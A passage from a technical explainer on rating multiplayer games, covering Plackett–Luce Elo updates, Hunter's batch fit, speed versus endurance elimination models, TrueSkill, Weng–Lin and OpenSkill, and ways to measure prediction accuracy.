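The logarithm of the product is a sum, with one term for each choice, so the gradient is a sum as well. Each choice produces one multinomial update among the players still without a place. For the likeliest finish at the lopsided table, with $K = 32$ and every chance computed from the ratings before the game, the changes are:

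| Player | Choosing first place | Choosing second | Choosing third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100, finishes first | +1.3 | | | +1.3 |
| 1500 (A), finishes second | −1.0 | +8.4 | | +7.4 |
| 1200, finishes third | −0.2 | −4.2 | +16.0 | +11.6 |
| 1200, finishes fourth | −0.2 | −4.2 | −16.0 | −20.4 |

The winner-only update uses only the first column of changes. Each column adds up to zero apart from rounding, so the totals do too.

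The extra columns speed up learning considerably. Among equal players at $K = 32$, the finishing-order update covers two-thirds of the distance to a player's true rating in about 11 games with four players and about 6 with a hundred, while the noise stays near 53 points. $K$ does not need rescaling for the size of the game. All-pairs Elo does almost as well for four players of similar strength if its step is reduced to remove the over-counting, so the practical gain in that case is mostly that the designer doesn't have to work out the correction.

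At the even table, finishing first to fourth changes a player's rating by +24.0, +13.3, −2.7 and −34.7 points respectively. The last-place player loses more points than the winner gains, having lost three choices in a row. This matters a good deal for racing data.

### Hunter's batch fit

Hunter extends the Bradley–Terry batch fit to the Plackett–Luce model. For winner-only results, his method repeats the step

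$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_g 1/\Gamma_g}$$

where $W_i$ is the number of games player $i$ has won, the sum runs over the games $i$ has played, and $\Gamma_g$ is the total strength at the table in game $g$, computed from the current values.

Multiplying and dividing by the old strength shows that the new strength is the old one times the ratio of the player's actual wins to the wins the current ratings predict. If a player has 20 wins and the ratings predict 10, the strength doubles, which adds about 120 points to the rating.

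Suppose four players meet in ten games, and A wins four while the others win two each. If all strengths start at 1, the model predicts 2.5 wins each. Multiplying each strength by actual wins over predicted wins raises A's to 4/2.5 = 1.6 and lowers the others' to 0.8. The total is still 4, so the model now predicts exactly four wins for A and two for each of the others, and the fit is complete. A's rating is 120 points above the rest. A real record, in which the opponents change from game to game, needs more rounds of this update.

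The model is hard to fit directly because the term $-\ln\Gamma_g$ ties the players' strengths together. Hunter replaces it with a straight line in $\Gamma_g$ that touches the true curve at the current strengths and lies below it elsewhere. The strengths then separate, so each player's best value can be found independently. Raising the simplified function also raises the true one, so no round can make the fit worse. For finishing orders, the numerator in each player's update becomes the number of games in which the player did not finish last, and the sum has a term for every choice in which the player was still available.

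The method finds a single best set of ratings only if, for every way of splitting the players into two groups, someone in each group has finished ahead of someone in the other. Hunter's example is the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which had 36 races of 43 drivers each. He removed four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered. Fitting the other 83 took 26 rounds and about 220,000 arithmetic operations, while Newton–Raphson, a more elaborate standard method, took 14.45 million to reach the same answer.

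The plain fit can give a driver an extreme rating from a single result, because nothing in it moves ratings toward the average. In the NASCAR ratings, a driver who entered one race and finished fourth was rated about 360 points above Mark Martin, who had the best average place among those who drove all season. Another, who finished 14th in his only race, was rated 26 points above Martin.

*Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi, 2025) adds such a pull by, in effect, giving every player one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary player of average strength. This also removes the need for connected groups.

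They also rearrange Hunter's step so that it takes fewer rounds. In the winner-only case, the new strength is

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{\text{games won}} (1 - p_i)}{\sum_{\text{games lost}} 1/\Gamma_g}$$

before the extra win and loss are added. On artificial data with 1,000 players and 100,000 games, the finishing-order version took 11 rounds where the older step took 169. On real records the saving ranged from about 2-fold to 70-fold.

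Yeung and colleagues then tested whether fitting whole games works better than splitting them into pairs. They fitted both versions to 80% of each dataset, measured how probable the fitted strengths made the remaining 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The whole-game fit was consistently better on artificial data that followed the Plackett–Luce model. It was also generally better on real data, except for an election where voters ranked candidates, on which the two were about equal. When they used only the first place in each ranking, the whole-game fit was at least as good on every dataset.

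These results favour whole-game fitting, but they are limited evidence about board games because the real data came from football tournaments, sushi and course preferences, an election and author order on scientific papers. Even the football World Cup groups consist of two-team matches, not multiplayer games. The test also scored both fits by the Plackett–Luce probability, which favours the method that maximises it.

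Haskin's test on the Halite bots, which used actual free-for-all games, shows that the fitting method matters as much as the model. Weng and Lin's version of the Plackett–Luce model, which updates ratings after each game, mispredicted 45.8% of the pairs, while the batch fit mispredicted 43.9%. *A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports* (Glickman and Hennessy, 2015) uses a model of the same family but lets each competitor's strength drift over time.

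### Choosing the best or removing the worst

Tony Stewart's average place in the NASCAR record was 12.6 and Rusty Wallace's was 13.2, yet the fit put Wallace about 40 points ahead. Both drove in all 36 races, so the strength of the opposition can't explain the gap. The model must weigh their places differently from a plain average. The −34.7 points for last place at the even table suggest that a few terrible finishes lower a driver's rating heavily, which may be a deeper problem with the model.

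Powell traces this to whether the model fills the places from first to last or eliminates players from last place up. He calls the first version speed-Elo and the second endure-Elo.

In the speed version, each player waits a random time for a success that is equally likely to come at any moment. Stronger players have higher success rates, and the first to succeed wins. Each player's chance of winning is their rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Plackett–Luce formula. The next player to succeed takes second place, and so on.

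The endurance version has failures instead. Each player has a failure rate $\lambda_i$, which is 1 divided by their strength. The first to fail finishes last, with probability

$$P(i \text{ finishes last}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The survivors continue under the same rule until one is left. After each elimination, the player who failed loses $K$ times their chance of surviving that round, and every survivor gains $K$ times their chance of failing. With two players, one fails exactly when the other wins, so both versions reduce to ordinary Elo.

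With three players they part company. Take failure rates of 1, 2 and 4, which put neighbouring players 120 points apart. In either version, the best player beats the middle one in 2/3 of games and the worst in 4/5, and the middle player beats the worst in 2/3. All the pairwise chances agree. In the speed version, the success rates are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the best player wins

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

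In the endurance version, one starts from 1, subtracts the chance of failing before each opponent, and adds back the chance of failing before both, which was subtracted twice:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+2} - \frac{1}{1+4} + \frac{1}{1+2+4} \approx 61\%$$

| Player | Wins, speed | Wins, endurance | Finishes last, speed | Finishes last, endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 57.1% | 61.0% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
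| Middle | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Worst | 14.3% | 10.5% | 61.0% | 57.1% |

Knowing exactly how often each player finishes ahead of each other player is not enough to determine each player's chance of winning. To calculate that chance, a system that models pairwise results must add an assumption about how those results combine.

Upsets at the top are rarer in the endurance version than in the speed version, but good players finish near the bottom more often. In the endurance version, the best player finishes last more often than the worst player wins, while the reverse is true in the speed version. The choice of version can greatly change an outsider's chance of winning. At the lopsided table, A's chance of winning is 3.0% in the speed version and 2.9% in the endurance version, but each 1200 player's chance drops from 0.54% to 0.13%.

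In the endurance version, Luce's principle still applies, but to who is eliminated instead of who wins. The relative odds of two players winning therefore depend on who else takes part. The best player is twice as likely to win as the middle one in a two-player game, and 2.13 times as likely once the worst player joins.

### The Formula One test

Powell argues that endurance describes most sports better than speed does. A constant rate suits failures, since an engine can break at any moment, but not finishes, since nobody completes a long race on the first lap. He suspects that modellers have preferred the speed version because its win probabilities are easier to compute.

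In his test on 873 Formula One races, every driver started each season with the same rating. Both versions used the same step, which corresponds to a $K$ of about 63 on the Elo scale.

The endurance version gave the winner a higher probability than the speed version did in 76.3% of races, and more than 2.18 times the probability in half of all races. Powell describes this as a betting contest in which a user of the speed version offers odds that seem fair by its own figures and a user of the endurance version bets against them. The endurance user would have more than doubled their money in half the races. In random samples of 18 races, about a season's worth, the endurance user came out ahead 99% of the time.

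The 2019 season shows why the endurance version did better. Charles Leclerc finished 20th in Monaco and 17th in Germany, then won in Belgium and Italy. Crashes and mechanical faults also sent Sebastian Vettel, Valtteri Bottas and Max Verstappen to the back of the field in some races. In the speed version, each such result lowered the driver's rating sharply. In a race between 20 equally rated drivers, finishing last loses about 162 points and winning gains only 59. The endurance version swaps the two figures, so it still rated these drivers as likely winners when they recovered.

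The size of the gap calls for some caution because the speed version is a weak baseline. The median probability it gave the winner was only 4.8%, whereas giving each of about 20 drivers the same chance would yield 5%. It therefore did no better than uniform guessing on half the races, and the shared, untuned $K$ may be partly responsible.

However, Powell cites a 2018 study by Daniel Henderson and Liam Kirrane that points to the same conclusion. They fitted variants of the Plackett–Luce model to Formula One results. The speed version predicted the top places better when they ignored the order of finishers below a certain place, which fits the idea that bad results carry little information. The endurance version did better than both forms of the speed version.

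Updating ratings takes as little computation under the endurance model as under the speed model, since each elimination needs only one sum. Predicting the winner takes much more, because the sum has four terms for three players but 524,288 for 20 drivers. Powell's program took 0.42 seconds for a field of 20 and about 14 seconds for 24, while the speed version took about two millionths of a second for 20. A battle royale has too many players for this calculation, so one would have to use bounds or simulate the eliminations.

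The endurance version also requires the order in which players were eliminated. Poker tournaments and battle royales record this order, and their rules match the model closely. Catan players are not eliminated one by one, and a result that lists only the winner gives no order for the rest. The multinomial update is the natural choice for such results, although its success model doesn't describe Catan literally either, since nobody can reach ten points on the first turn. A site that records finishing orders can run both versions over its past games, tune $K$ for each, and keep the one that gave the actual winners higher probabilities.

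## TrueSkill and other ratings that track uncertainty

Suppose two players both have an Elo rating of 1500, but one has played 500 games and the other joined today and received 1500 as a starting value. Elo gives each a 50% chance of winning and, with $K = 32$, moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. But one game should change the estimate of the newcomer's skill a great deal and the veteran's very little.

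Larger K-factors for newcomers solve only part of this problem, because they ignore how certain the opponent's rating is. A win over a veteran of known strength is better evidence than a win over another newcomer, who could be a beginner or an expert. But under FIDE's rules, a newcomer gains 20 points for either win if both players have the same rating.

Tracking the uncertainty in each rating deals with both cases. In 1999 the statistician Mark Glickman published Glicko, which stores a mean and a measure of uncertainty for each player. It covers only two-player games. TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research presented in 2006, does the same for any number of players or teams. Microsoft built it into Xbox Live, its console gaming service.

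### Skill, performance and luck

TrueSkill represents its estimate of a player's skill as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A newcomer starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$, or about 8.3, so nearly all of the curve lies between 0 and 50. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance in each game varies randomly around their true skill, with a standard deviation $\beta$ of 25/6, or about 4.2, and that players finish in order of performance.

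The constant $\beta$ measures how much luck affects a single game. If both skills were known exactly, a player with a lead of $\beta$ would win 76% of two-player games, the same as with a 200-point Elo lead. One TrueSkill point is therefore worth about 48 Elo points, and a newcomer's $\sigma$ is about 400 Elo points.

The default $\beta$ doesn't suit every game. It implies that a player one starting deviation above the average beats an average player 92% of the time, which seems too high for Catan. Herbrich and colleagues observed that games of chance such as UNO and single games of backgammon have a narrow spread of skill. Moser's *The Math Behind TrueSkill* (2010) describes $\beta$ as the length of one link in a chain of skill levels, and a game that depends heavily on luck has few links. Doubling $\beta$ would lower the 92% to 76%.

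### The two-player update

Before a game, the difference between the two performances has a mean of $\mu_w - \mu_l$, where $w$ is the eventual winner and $l$ the loser. Its variance is

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$$

The result reveals that this difference was positive. TrueSkill cuts off the negative part of the curve, works out the mean and variance of what is left, and passes part of the change back to each player's skill. With $t = (\mu_w - \mu_l)/c$, two correction functions describe the change:

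$$V(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad W(t) = V(t)\,\bigl(V(t) + t\bigr)$$

Here $\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$ and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under it to the left of $t$. The update is

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}V(t), \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}V(t)$$

$$\sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}W(t)\right) \quad \text{for both players}$$

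$V$ has the same role as Elo's $S - E$. It is 0.80 when the means are equal, 0.29 when the winner's mean is higher by $c$, and 1.53 when the winner's mean is lower by $c$. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, so a result without draws never increases $\sigma$.

When two newcomers play a game that can't be drawn, the difference between their performances has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 13.2 before the result is known. Once one of them wins, the expected difference between the winner's performance and the loser's rises to 10.5. Uncertainty about each player's skill accounts for 40% of the variance, so TrueSkill raises the winner's mean by 40% of 10.5, or 4.2 points, and lowers the loser's by the same amount. It attributes the remaining 20% to random variation in performance. The winner's mean goes from 25 to 29.2 and the loser's from 25 to 20.8, and both end with a $\sigma$ of 7.2.

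After a game, the exact probability curve for a player's skill is slightly lopsided. TrueSkill replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and uses that as the starting point for the next game.

### Where the step size comes from

TrueSkill adds a small constant $\tau^2$, with $\tau = 25/300$, to each player's variance before every game. Without it, $\sigma$ would shrink towards zero and the rating would stop responding to new results. Winn's *Allowing the skills to vary* describes this happening during testing with real players. Some people practised and improved, but their ratings stayed low.

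With the constant in place, $\sigma$ levels off at about 0.79 in a long run of even two-player games. Calling a player with that $\sigma$ a veteran, these are the changes for four results:

| Winner | Loser | Winner's mean | Loser's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, 25 | Newcomer, 25 | +4.21 | −4.21 |
| Newcomer, 25 | Veteran, 25 | +5.41 | −0.05 |
| Veteran, 25 | Veteran, 25 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Veteran, 25 | Veteran, 37.5 | +0.26 | −0.26 |

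In TrueSkill, a game against a veteran gives more information about a newcomer's skill than a game against another newcomer, but it hardly moves the veteran's rating. The changes to the two players' means therefore don't sum to zero.

Between equal veterans, each mean moves by exactly $\tau$, or 4 Elo points, as it would in Elo with $K = 8$. By the earlier estimate, a rating with that $K$ needs about 87 games to close two-thirds of a gap. This fits Microsoft Research's stated design goal of following a large change in skill within 50 to 100 games. The last row uses the gap between A and the 2100 player at the lopsided table. There a rating moves 12 Elo points, while Elo with $K = 8$ could never move it more than 8. $V$ has no upper limit, so a big enough upset can move a TrueSkill rating a long way.

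TrueSkill applies the constant $\tau$ once per game, however much time has passed, so a player who returns after two years has the same $\sigma$ as when they left. Glicko instead increases the uncertainty with time.

### Draws

TrueSkill counts a game as drawn when the two performances lie within a margin $\varepsilon$ of each other. The designer sets $\varepsilon$ from the share of games between equals that end in a draw:

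$$\text{draw probability} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right) - 1$$

A 10% draw probability gives $\varepsilon = 0.74$. A win now means the winner was ahead by more than $\varepsilon$, so $t$ becomes $t - \varepsilon/c$ in both correction functions. Heungsub Lee's Python package for TrueSkill defaults to 10%, so two newcomers move to 29.4 and 20.6 instead of the 29.2 and 20.8 they would get with a draw probability of zero. The probability should be zero for a game without draws.

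If the newcomers draw, both means stay at 25, but $\sigma$ falls to 6.46, lower than after a win. A win shows only that one player did better, by an unknown amount, while a draw limits the difference in both directions. In its description of the update, Microsoft Research incorrectly writes that a draw between players with similar means leaves their uncertainty unchanged.

### Games with more than two players

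A finishing order of four players means that $p_1 > p_2 > p_3 > p_4$, where $p_i$ is the performance of the player in place $i$. Three comparisons between neighbours are enough to state this. Kerrigan's method also compares only neighbours, but it treats each comparison as a separate two-player game and squeezes the ratings together. TrueSkill's comparisons share the same performances. If the second-placed player beat two others, that player probably performed well, so the winner's victory over that player counts for more.

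The three comparisons affect each other, so TrueSkill solves them by repetition:

1. It starts each player's performance at their mean, with variance $\sigma^2 + \beta^2$.
2. It applies the two-player correction to first and second place, which lowers the estimate of the second player's performance.
3. It compares this revised second place with third, and then the revised third place with fourth.
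4. It works back up the order. Each comparison uses estimates from which its own earlier contribution has been removed, so that no evidence counts twice.
5. It repeats the passes until the numbers stop changing, and only then converts the performances into new skills.

This is a form of expectation propagation, a technique that Minka developed in 2001 for approximating difficult probability calculations. These are the results for four newcomers, again without draws:

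| Place | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $\mu - 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.7 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Second | 27.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Third | 22.8 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 17.3 | 6.4 | −1.9 |

The first comparison alone would put the winner at 29.2, and the other two add the remaining 3.5 points. When all four players start equal, one can also calculate the exact answer from the average values of the highest, second-highest and lower draws from a bell curve. TrueSkill's figures are within about 0.01 of it.

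The players in the middle have smaller deviations because they have opponents ranked both above and below them, whereas the winner could be far better than the result required. In Microsoft Research's example with eight newcomers, the winner rises to 36.8 with a $\sigma$ of 5.7, while the players in fourth and fifth place have a $\sigma$ of 4.9.

Ranking players therefore takes fewer games when each game has more players. Microsoft Research puts the minimum at 12 games per player with two players in each game, five with four players and three with eight. These figures assume that each game yields as much information as its finishing order can hold, so Microsoft Research says the actual number can be up to three times higher.

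### When only the winner is known

Many Catan groups record only the winner, but the usual TrueSkill software requires a place for every player. The obvious workaround is to enter the winner first and everyone else tied for second. However, TrueSkill treats a tie as a draw, meaning that the losers' performances were nearly equal, which nobody observed.

The effect is large even for four newcomers. The middle row of this table is the exact answer under TrueSkill's model when the losers' order is unknown, and the last row uses the default 10% draw probability:

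| Result entered | Winner's $\mu$ | Winner's $\sigma$ | Losers' $\mu$ | Losers' $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finishing order | 32.7 | 6.4 | 27.2, 22.8, 17.3 | 5.8, 5.8, 6.4 |
| Winner only | 32.7 | 6.4 | 22.4 each | 7.3 each |
| Losers tied | 30.4 | 6.5 | 23.2 each | 5.4 each |

With tied losers, the winner gains 5.4 points instead of 7.7, because beating three identical performances is easier than beating the best of three varied ones. The error in the losers' deviations is worse. They fall to 5.4, lower than for any player in the full finishing order, so the system assigns the least uncertainty to the players it has the least information about. Their ratings then move too little in later games. When the losers differ in skill, the false draws also pull their ratings together, as they did in pairwise Elo.

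The chain of comparisons adds another fault, which Herbrich and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote and Nikolenko and Sirotkin, in *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System*, work through for this very case of one winner and three tied losers. The chain requires

$$p_2 < p_1 - \varepsilon, \qquad |p_2 - p_3| \le \varepsilon, \qquad |p_3 - p_4| \le \varepsilon$$

So at a table of four, $p_3$ can almost equal the winner's performance and $p_4$ can exceed it, but by less than a point. If 99 losers of a battle royale shared second place, though, the last player in the chain could outperform the winner by up to 97 margins, or about 72 points, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 50.

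Nikolenko and Sirotkin ran into this with tournaments of the Russian quiz game "What? Where? When?", in which thousands of teams could share 30 or 40 places. They gave each place its own performance level and required every team in that place to perform close to it. Their version predicted 110 of 150 tournaments better than the original and 40 worse. The change improves how real ties are handled, but it would not help a Catan group, whose losers didn't actually tie.

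When only the winner is known, a correct treatment compares the winner with each loser but doesn't compare the losers with one another. At a table of four, this takes three comparisons that all share the winner's performance, and the same message passing can handle them. Someone using a package that accepts only finishing places would have to change its code. The alternative is an update based on the Plackett–Luce probability of winning, which doesn't require the losers' finishing order.

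### The published score

Sorting a leaderboard by $\mu$ would put lucky newcomers at the top. TrueSkill instead publishes a conservative score, $\mu - 3\sigma$, which is 0 for a newcomer. Under a bell curve, the true skill is above this score with a probability of 99.9%. (Microsoft Research rounds this down to 99%, and OpenSkill, a free package discussed below, gives 99.7%, which is the chance of being within three deviations on either side.)

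In one of Microsoft Research's examples, a player with $\mu = 30$ and $\sigma = 5$ has a published score of 15, and a friend with $\mu = 28$ and $\sigma = 2$ has a score of 22. The friend ranks higher, yet the model gives the first player a 60% chance of beating the friend. Predictions and matchmaking should therefore use $\mu$ and $\sigma$, not the published score.

The score can also move against the result. After one four-player game, the newcomer in third place loses 2.2 points of $\mu$ but rises from 0 to 5.3 on the leaderboard because $\sigma$ shrinks. Conversely, a veteran player of the racing game Project Gotham Racing 3 complained of dropping about 50 places after winning a race against three lower-ranked opponents. Microsoft Research confirmed that this was not a bug. The win was so predictable that it provided no new information about the player's skill, but $\tau$ had still increased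 the uncertainty before the race, which lowered the score.

A single win of this kind lowers a settled player's rating by only about 0.013 points, so the 50-place drop reflects a crowded leaderboard more than a large rating loss. A hundred in a row would lower it by about 1 point. This gives strong players a small reason to avoid weak opponents. Ebtekar and Liu say they know of no proofs about incentives for TrueSkill, unlike for their own system.

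Sites can subtract a smaller penalty for uncertainty. The online strategy game Beyond All Reason shows $\mu - \sigma$, with a minimum of zero, and predicts match results from the underlying skill.

### Weng and Lin's closed formulas

TrueSkill's update has no short formula for more than two players, so Weng and Lin looked for an update that has one. They write down the probability of the result, as in the derivation of Elo, and take its slope at the players' current means. The slope determines the change in $\mu$, and the rate at which the slope changes determines how much $\sigma$ shrinks.

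Using only the current means ignores how uncertain they are. Weng and Lin checked this against the exact two-player Gaussian answer and found that adding each player's $\sigma^2$ to $\beta^2$ removes the error. With that correction, their two-player Gaussian update is the same as TrueSkill's.

They recommend two versions for larger games, both with the logistic curve. One splits the game into all its pairs. Let $S_{ij}$ be 1, 0.5 or 0 as before, and let

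$$c_{ij} = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 + 2\beta^2}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{e^{\mu_i/c_{ij}}}{e^{\mu_i/c_{ij}} + e^{\mu_j/c_{ij}}}$$

Then

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \sum_j \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c_{ij}}(S_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

$$\sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \sum_j \frac{\sigma_i}{c_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c_{ij}^2}\,E_{ij}(1 - E_{ij})\right)$$

This is pairwise Elo with a K-factor of $\sigma_i^2/c_{ij}$ for each pair. Weng and Lin added the extra factor $\sigma_i/c_{ij}$ in the second line by judgement, because $\sigma$ otherwise shrinks too fast. A floor also stops the bracketed term from reaching zero.

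The other version uses the Plackett–Luce model. Let $p_{i,q}$ be player $i$'s chance of being chosen for place $q$ among the players still without a place, computed from $e^{\mu/c}$ as the strength, and let $c$ now cover the whole table:

$$c = \sqrt{\sum_j (\sigma_j^2 + \beta^2)}, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\left(1 - \sum_{q \le \text{place}_i} p_{i,q}\right)$$

The variance shrinks in the same way as before, with $p_{i,q}(1 - p_{i,q})$ in place of $E_{ij}(1 - E_{ij})$. Four newcomers give these results, with $\sigma$ after the ± sign:

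| Place | TrueSkill | Weng–Lin, all pairs | Weng–Lin, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.7 ± 6.4 | 32.9 ± 7.5 | 27.8 ± 8.3 |
| Second | 27.2 ± 5.8 | 27.6 ± 7.5 | 26.6 ± 8.2 |
| Third | 22.8 ± 5.8 | 22.4 ± 7.5 | 24.7 ± 8.1 |
| Fourth | 17.3 ± 6.4 | 17.1 ± 7.5 | 21.0 ± 8.1 |

The Plackett–Luce changes are +2.8, +1.6, −0.3 and −4.0, in the same proportions as the +24.0, +13.3, −2.7 and −34.7 of the finishing-order update with $K = 32$. Weng and Lin's rule is the finishing-order update with a K-factor of $\sigma_i^2/c$ for each player, and its penalty for last place is just as heavy relative to the other changes.

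The three columns use slightly different scales. Between players whose skills are known exactly, a lead of $\beta$ means a 76% chance of winning in TrueSkill but 67% in Weng and Lin's logistic versions. A site that changes system should recompute its ratings from the game record instead of carrying over the old ones.

When only the winner is recorded, the update uses only the choice of first place. The winner gains $\sigma_i^2/c$ times one minus their chance of winning, and each loser drops $\sigma_i^2/c$ times their own chance of winning. This is the multinomial Elo update with an error bar on each rating, and it is probably the simplest sound option for a Catan group that wants error bars. Entering the losers as tied would distort the ratings here too. With three tied losers, Weng and Lin's tie rule adds a term proportional to 1/3 minus the player's chance of being the best of the three,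 which lowers the strongest loser's rating and raises the weakest's.

### OpenSkill

Weng and Lin's formulas take fewer than 100 lines of F# code, compared with more than 500 for TrueSkill. On nearly 6,000 free-for-all games of Halo 2, the all-pairs version was about as accurate as TrueSkill and took 1.2 seconds instead of 13. Another version, which kept TrueSkill's bell curve but summed over all pairs, did much worse on those games, probably because $\sigma$ fell almost to zero and the means became extreme.

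OpenSkill is a free Python package that implements five of these models, with the same starting values as TrueSkill, 25 and 8.333. In a benchmark of its JavaScript version, the Plackett–Luce model made about 23,500 updates a second, the all-pairs logistic model 62,600 and TrueSkill 3,000. Any of these is fast enough for a board-game club, so the licence may matter more. Lee notes that Microsoft allows only Xbox Live games and non-commercial projects to use TrueSkill, whereas OpenSkill has an open licence.

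OpenSkill's *User Manual* recommends the Plackett–Luce model unless matches are large. The reason for the exception may be that $c$ adds up every player's uncertainty, so it grows with the number of players and makes each rating change smaller. Under Plackett–Luce, the winner of a hundred-player game between newcomers gains 0.7 points, while the last-place player loses 3.1. The same winner would gain about 18.7 points under TrueSkill's model.

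Because $c$ grows with the number of players, the same rating gap also counts for less in a larger game. When every player has a $\sigma$ of 1, a lead of $\beta$ makes a player 2.0 times as strong as the opponent in a two-player game, but only 1.6 times as strong as each opponent in a four-player game. In the plain Plackett–Luce model, this ratio is the same for any number of players. Weng and Lin mention that each choice could have its own $c$, but they kept the simpler version with a single $c$.

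### TrueSkill Through Time

TrueSkill processes games in order and does not revise earlier updates. If a newcomer beats an unknown opponent who later turns out to be a champion, the newcomer's rating never receives extra credit for the win, because TrueSkill updated it before there was evidence of the opponent's strength.

Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, show that TrueSkill's ratings depend on the order of the games, using three players whose skill never changes. A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, so each has one win and one loss. With $\beta = 1$ and everyone starting at 0 with a $\sigma$ of 6, TrueSkill leaves A at −2.7, B at 0.1 and C at 0.2. A ends up lowest because A's win came against an opponent of unknown skill, while A's loss came against C, whose rating had already dropped after losing to B.

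TrueSkill Through Time, which a group including Herbrich and Graepel first described in 2007, links each player's skill at one date to their skill at the next, allowing for some drift in between. For each game, it combines the evidence about a player's skill from all their other games, earlier and later. It repeats this over the whole record until the estimates stop changing, usually after a few passes. In the example, all three players end at 0, with a $\sigma$ of 2.4.

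Unlike an ordinary batch fit, the method allows skill to change. A player who wins 25 of 100 games and then 75 of the next 100 gets a rising skill curve instead of a single rating in the middle. The amount of change it allows can also depend on the time between games, so a long absence makes the player's rating more uncertain.

Landfried and Mocskos applied the method to 447,000 men's tennis matches from 1915 to 2020. Their curves put the best players of the 1980s above those of the 1990s and about level with Federer, Nadal and Djokovic in 2020. Comparisons across decades are the weakest part of such a fit. Game results depend only on differences in skill, so if everybody improved at the same pace, the results would look the same as if nobody had improved. The model links the eras through a chain of overlapping careers and an assumption about how fast individual players change.

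Like any batch fit, the method needs the full record of games, and each new game can revise old estimates. It therefore suits historical rankings and research better than a public leaderboard, where players may not accept changes to last month's ratings. Landfried and Mocskos published Julia, Python and R versions, which all handle games with several players or teams.

### TrueSkill 2

*TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill. Besides the finishing order, it uses a player's experience, whether they joined as part of a squad, how many opponents they killed, how often they quit, and their skill in other modes of the same game. Microsoft Research introduced it with Gears of War 4 and later used it in Halo 5 and Halo Infinite. Microsoft Research reports that it identifies a new player's skill much faster than TrueSkill does.

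Some of these additions would make sense for board games. A site could start someone's four-player Catan rating from their two-player results, or expect beginners to improve quickly over their first few games.

Using kills is more controversial, and Microsoft's own researchers had argued against it. In their FAQ for the original system, they told a Halo 3 player who wanted credit for outscoring his team that any individual measure leads people to chase the measure instead of the win. Graepel and Herbrich likewise warned that rewarding captured flags would have players fighting their own teammates for the flag. TrueSkill 2 accepts some of that risk to learn skills faster, mainly because a team result gives so little information about each member. Microsoft Research estimates that learning skills takes at least 91 games per player with two teams of eight, compared with three in an eight-player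 free-for-all. The finishing order in a free-for-all already separates the players, so counting kills helps much less.

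## Which systems predict results best

Microsoft Research presented TrueSkill as more accurate than Elo, and Weng and Lin presented their formulas as faster than TrueSkill and about as accurate. Both claims rest on tests that run each system over past games and measure how well its ratings predict the results.

### Predicting before updating

The usual test goes through the games in order. For each game, the tester predicts the result from the current ratings, scores the prediction, and then updates the ratings, so that no result influences its own prediction. Haskin's Halite test instead held out a random tenth of the games. Some of these were played before games he used to fit the ratings, which is harmless only because the bots never changed.

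The most common way to score a prediction is the pair error, the share of pairs of players that the ratings put in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties it equals 1 minus twice the pair error, so the two measures always agree on which system predicts better. In a free-for-all, accuracy is the share of players whose exact place the ratings predicted. Rank error is the average distance between predicted and actual places.

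These measures treat a mistake about first place like a mistake about last. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that comes from research on search engines, gives the top places more weight. In the version that Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021), in *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Team-based Battle Royale Games*, use for games, it is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i w_i/(1 + d_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

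where $d_i$ is the rank error for the player who finished in place $i$. First place has a weight of 1, second 0.63, fourth 0.43 and hundredth 0.15. A perfect prediction scores 1.

Suppose A, B, C and D finish a game in that order. System X predicted B, A, C, D, and system Y predicted A, D, C, B.

| Measure | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | X |
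| Average rank error | 0.5 | 1.0 | X |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| NDCG | 0.68 | 0.72 | Y |

X's prediction was closer to the full finishing order, but only Y predicted the winner correctly. That would make Y the better system for Catan, where only winning matters, and X the better system for matchmaking, which requires knowing every player's level.

All of these measures use only the order of the ratings and ignore how high a probability the system gave each result. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual result, so values closer to zero are better. At the lopsided table, the Plackett–Luce model and Narula's averaging formula make the 2100 player the favourite, so they name the right winner equally often. But Plackett–Luce gives that player a 96% chance of winning, while Narula's formula, rescaled so that the four expected scores add up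 to 1, gives 59%. If the Plackett–Luce chances are correct, the log-likelihood averages −0.20 per game for Plackett–Luce and −0.57 for Narula's formula.

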